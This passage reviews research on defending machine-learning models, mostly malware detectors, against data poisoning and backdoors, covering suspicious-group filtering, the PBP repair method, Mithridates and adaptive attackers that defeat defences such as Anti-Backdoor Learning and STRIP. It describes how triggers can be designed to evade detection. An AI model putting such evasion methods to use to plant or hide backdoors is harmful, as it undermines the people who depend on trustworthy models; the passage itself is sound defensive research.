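The researchers expected a model trained on clean data to have a high loss on poisoned groups, because it wouldn't have learned to associate the trigger with benign files. In a second version, they also measured how much the loss on each group fell after the model trained on it, and marked groups with unusually large drops as suspicious.

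The company can discard the suspicious groups or "patch" them by overwriting their important features with values from trusted files. The next table gives attack success rates for the second version with LightGBM, averaged over two runs.

| Poisoning rate | Trigger values | No defence | Discarding | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Chosen separately | 24.5% | 5.6% | 19.5% |
| 1% | Chosen separately | 34.3% | 6.5% | 36.1% |
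| 2% | Chosen separately | 59.4% | 6.4% | 47.2% |
| 4% | Chosen separately | 98.7% | 7.0% | Not reported |
| 0.5% | Common combination | 3.9% | 1.4% | 19.9% |
| 1% | Common combination | 9.1% | 1.8% | 36.0% |
| 2% | Common combination | 19.2% | 1.5% | 36.4% |
| 4% | Common combination | 49.0% | 1.5% | Not reported |

Discarding worked at every poisoning rate, including against the common combinations that Isolation Forest had missed. Patching was unreliable and often made the attack stronger, but it caused fewer false alarms. With separately chosen values and 1% poisoning, the model wrongly flagged 1.68% of benign files after patching and 2.08% after discarding, a difference of 4,000 per million.

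This defender needs the whole training set and enough computing power to retrain the model many times, but does not need trusted files. Severi and colleagues consider this an important advantage, because experts have to analyse a program to confirm that nobody has tampered with it. The method also works with any type of classifier.

An attacker who knew the method could build the trigger from a mix of important and unimportant features, so that the poisoned files no longer fell into the same groups. The researchers expect this would also weaken the attack, but they did not test it.

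### Repairing a trained model

A company that buys a trained model without its training data cannot filter that data for poison. PBP, the method by Nguyen and colleagues, instead tries to remove the backdoor from the model itself. It relies on statistics that some neural networks store about their activations, the outputs of their neurons. Any poison in the training data also influenced those statistics.

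PBP first trains a new network on clean files, with two goals:

total loss = classification loss + *α* · mismatch with the suspect network's activations

Here *α* sets the weight of the second goal. To match the activations, the new network has to copy the suspect network's behavior, which the researchers argue includes its backdoor. PBP marks the neurons with the largest training updates, since these probably carry the backdoor. It then adds random noise to the suspect network and fine-tunes it on clean files. In alternate rounds, it reverses the updates to the marked neurons to move them away from what they had learned.

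On EMBER, PBP cut the share of triggered malware that the network missed from about 99% to between 15% and 18%. Five other fine-tuning methods made practically no difference. But a clean network had missed up to 90% of the same malware, so undoing the poisoning alone would not have brought the figure down to 15%. PBP apparently also made the network more likely to flag files as malware. This fits the drop in accuracy on ordinary files from about 99% to 96.5%, which came mostly from flagging more harmless programs.

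The Android results are better evidence about backdoors. The researchers used the *Jigsaw Puzzle* attack, which protects a single malware family, and a clean network detected nearly all of the triggered apps. PBP cut the attack's success rate from 83–100% to 1–13%. Accuracy fell by nearly 2 percentage points, but further training recovered part of the loss.

A defender using PBP needs access to the network's internals and a set of clean files, but doesn't have to know anything about the trigger or the poisoning rate. The main tests used 10% of the training data as the clean set, though 983 apps, or 1%, were enough to weaken the Android attack. PBP can't repair a model made of decision trees, such as LightGBM.

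### Measuring how much poison a model tolerates

A company could also try to make its training less sensitive to small amounts of poison of any kind. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023), in *Mithridates*, start by measuring a "resistance point". Let *A*(*p*) be the backdoor's success rate when the attacker poisons a share *p* of the data. The resistance point *p*° is roughly where the success rate is halfway between its lowest and highest values:

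*A*(*p*°) = ½ · (*A*(0) + *A*(1))

The company doesn't know which trigger an attacker will use, so it tests an artificial one that covers 5% of each input and is very easy to learn. It reasons that a realistic attack would use a smaller or more complicated trigger and therefore need more poison. An attacker who can change 5% of an input could probably fool a clean model anyway.

Developers already try many training settings, such as the learning rate, to find the most accurate model. Mithridates also searches for settings that keep the artificial backdoor from working. On CIFAR-10, the resistance point rose from 0.006% to 0.032%, or from 3 images to 16, and accuracy fell from 89.3% to 86.5%. Across five image and text datasets, the resistance point rose by a factor of 2.5 to 5.3, and accuracy fell by 1.3 to 3.3 percentage points. The new settings also raised the amount of poison needed for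 four more realistic backdoors by a factor of 2.7 to 3.7.

Making the CIFAR-10 model about nine times as resistant to poisoning lowered its accuracy by 15 points, and making it a hundred times as resistant lowered it by 42. The resistant settings also reduced accuracy on a class with few training images, since a model that doesn't learn from small groups of poisoned examples may not learn from small groups of genuine ones either.

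The defender needs control over the training settings and an estimate of the share of the data an attacker could poison. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest lowering that share by using more reliable sources or setting quotas on contributors, which would help regardless of what the attacker knows.

Their method is less suited to the informed attackers who concern malware companies. They exclude attacks that derive the trigger from advance knowledge of the model, and they did not test malware detectors, where the assumption that the artificial trigger is the easiest to learn may not hold. In one of the tests by Tian and colleagues on EMBER, a single well-chosen poisoned file was enough for the attack to succeed.

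### Attackers who know the defence

Many defences assume that a model learns poisoned examples faster than clean ones, because the trigger is a simple clue. An attacker who knows this can choose examples that are harder to learn. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes a test of such an attacker on CIFAR-10. The defence adds an extra branch to the network, meant to absorb the backdoor early in training. The attacker knew about the defence, the network's architecture and all the clean data, and tried to slow down the learning of the poisoned images. The attack succeeded 99.99% of the time without the defence and never with it. Accuracy on clean images was also higher with the defence (94.5%) than without it (88.2%).

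The same assumption failed on malware, even though the attacker hadn't tailored the attack to any defence. Before adding the trigger, Xin and colleagues altered benign programs to look malicious to the detector. This makes the programs hard to learn. They tried Anti-Backdoor Learning, a defence that isolates the examples a model learns most easily. On MalConv, it isolated none of the 320 poisoned programs. The attack still succeeded 99.9% of the time, while the detector's accuracy on clean files fell from 98.9% to 56%. On MalConvGCG, the defence stopped the attack but left the detector no better than chance.

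Two other defences did little more:

- **STRIP** mixes benign content into each incoming file and looks for predictions that stay suspiciously stable. At a setting that rejected 5% of clean files, it accepted every file with the trigger.
- **Fine-Pruning** removes neurons that clean files rarely activate. It reduced the attack's success rate from 95% to 89% on MalConv and from 22% to 15% on MalConvGCG.

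The image result shows that a defence can succeed even when the attacker knows how it works. For feature-based malware detectors, the best candidate for such a defence is the 2024 method of discarding suspicious groups, which stopped both kinds of trigger in the experiments. A fair test would give the attacker the feature list and the grouping method, then let them redesign the trigger to spread the poison across many groups.
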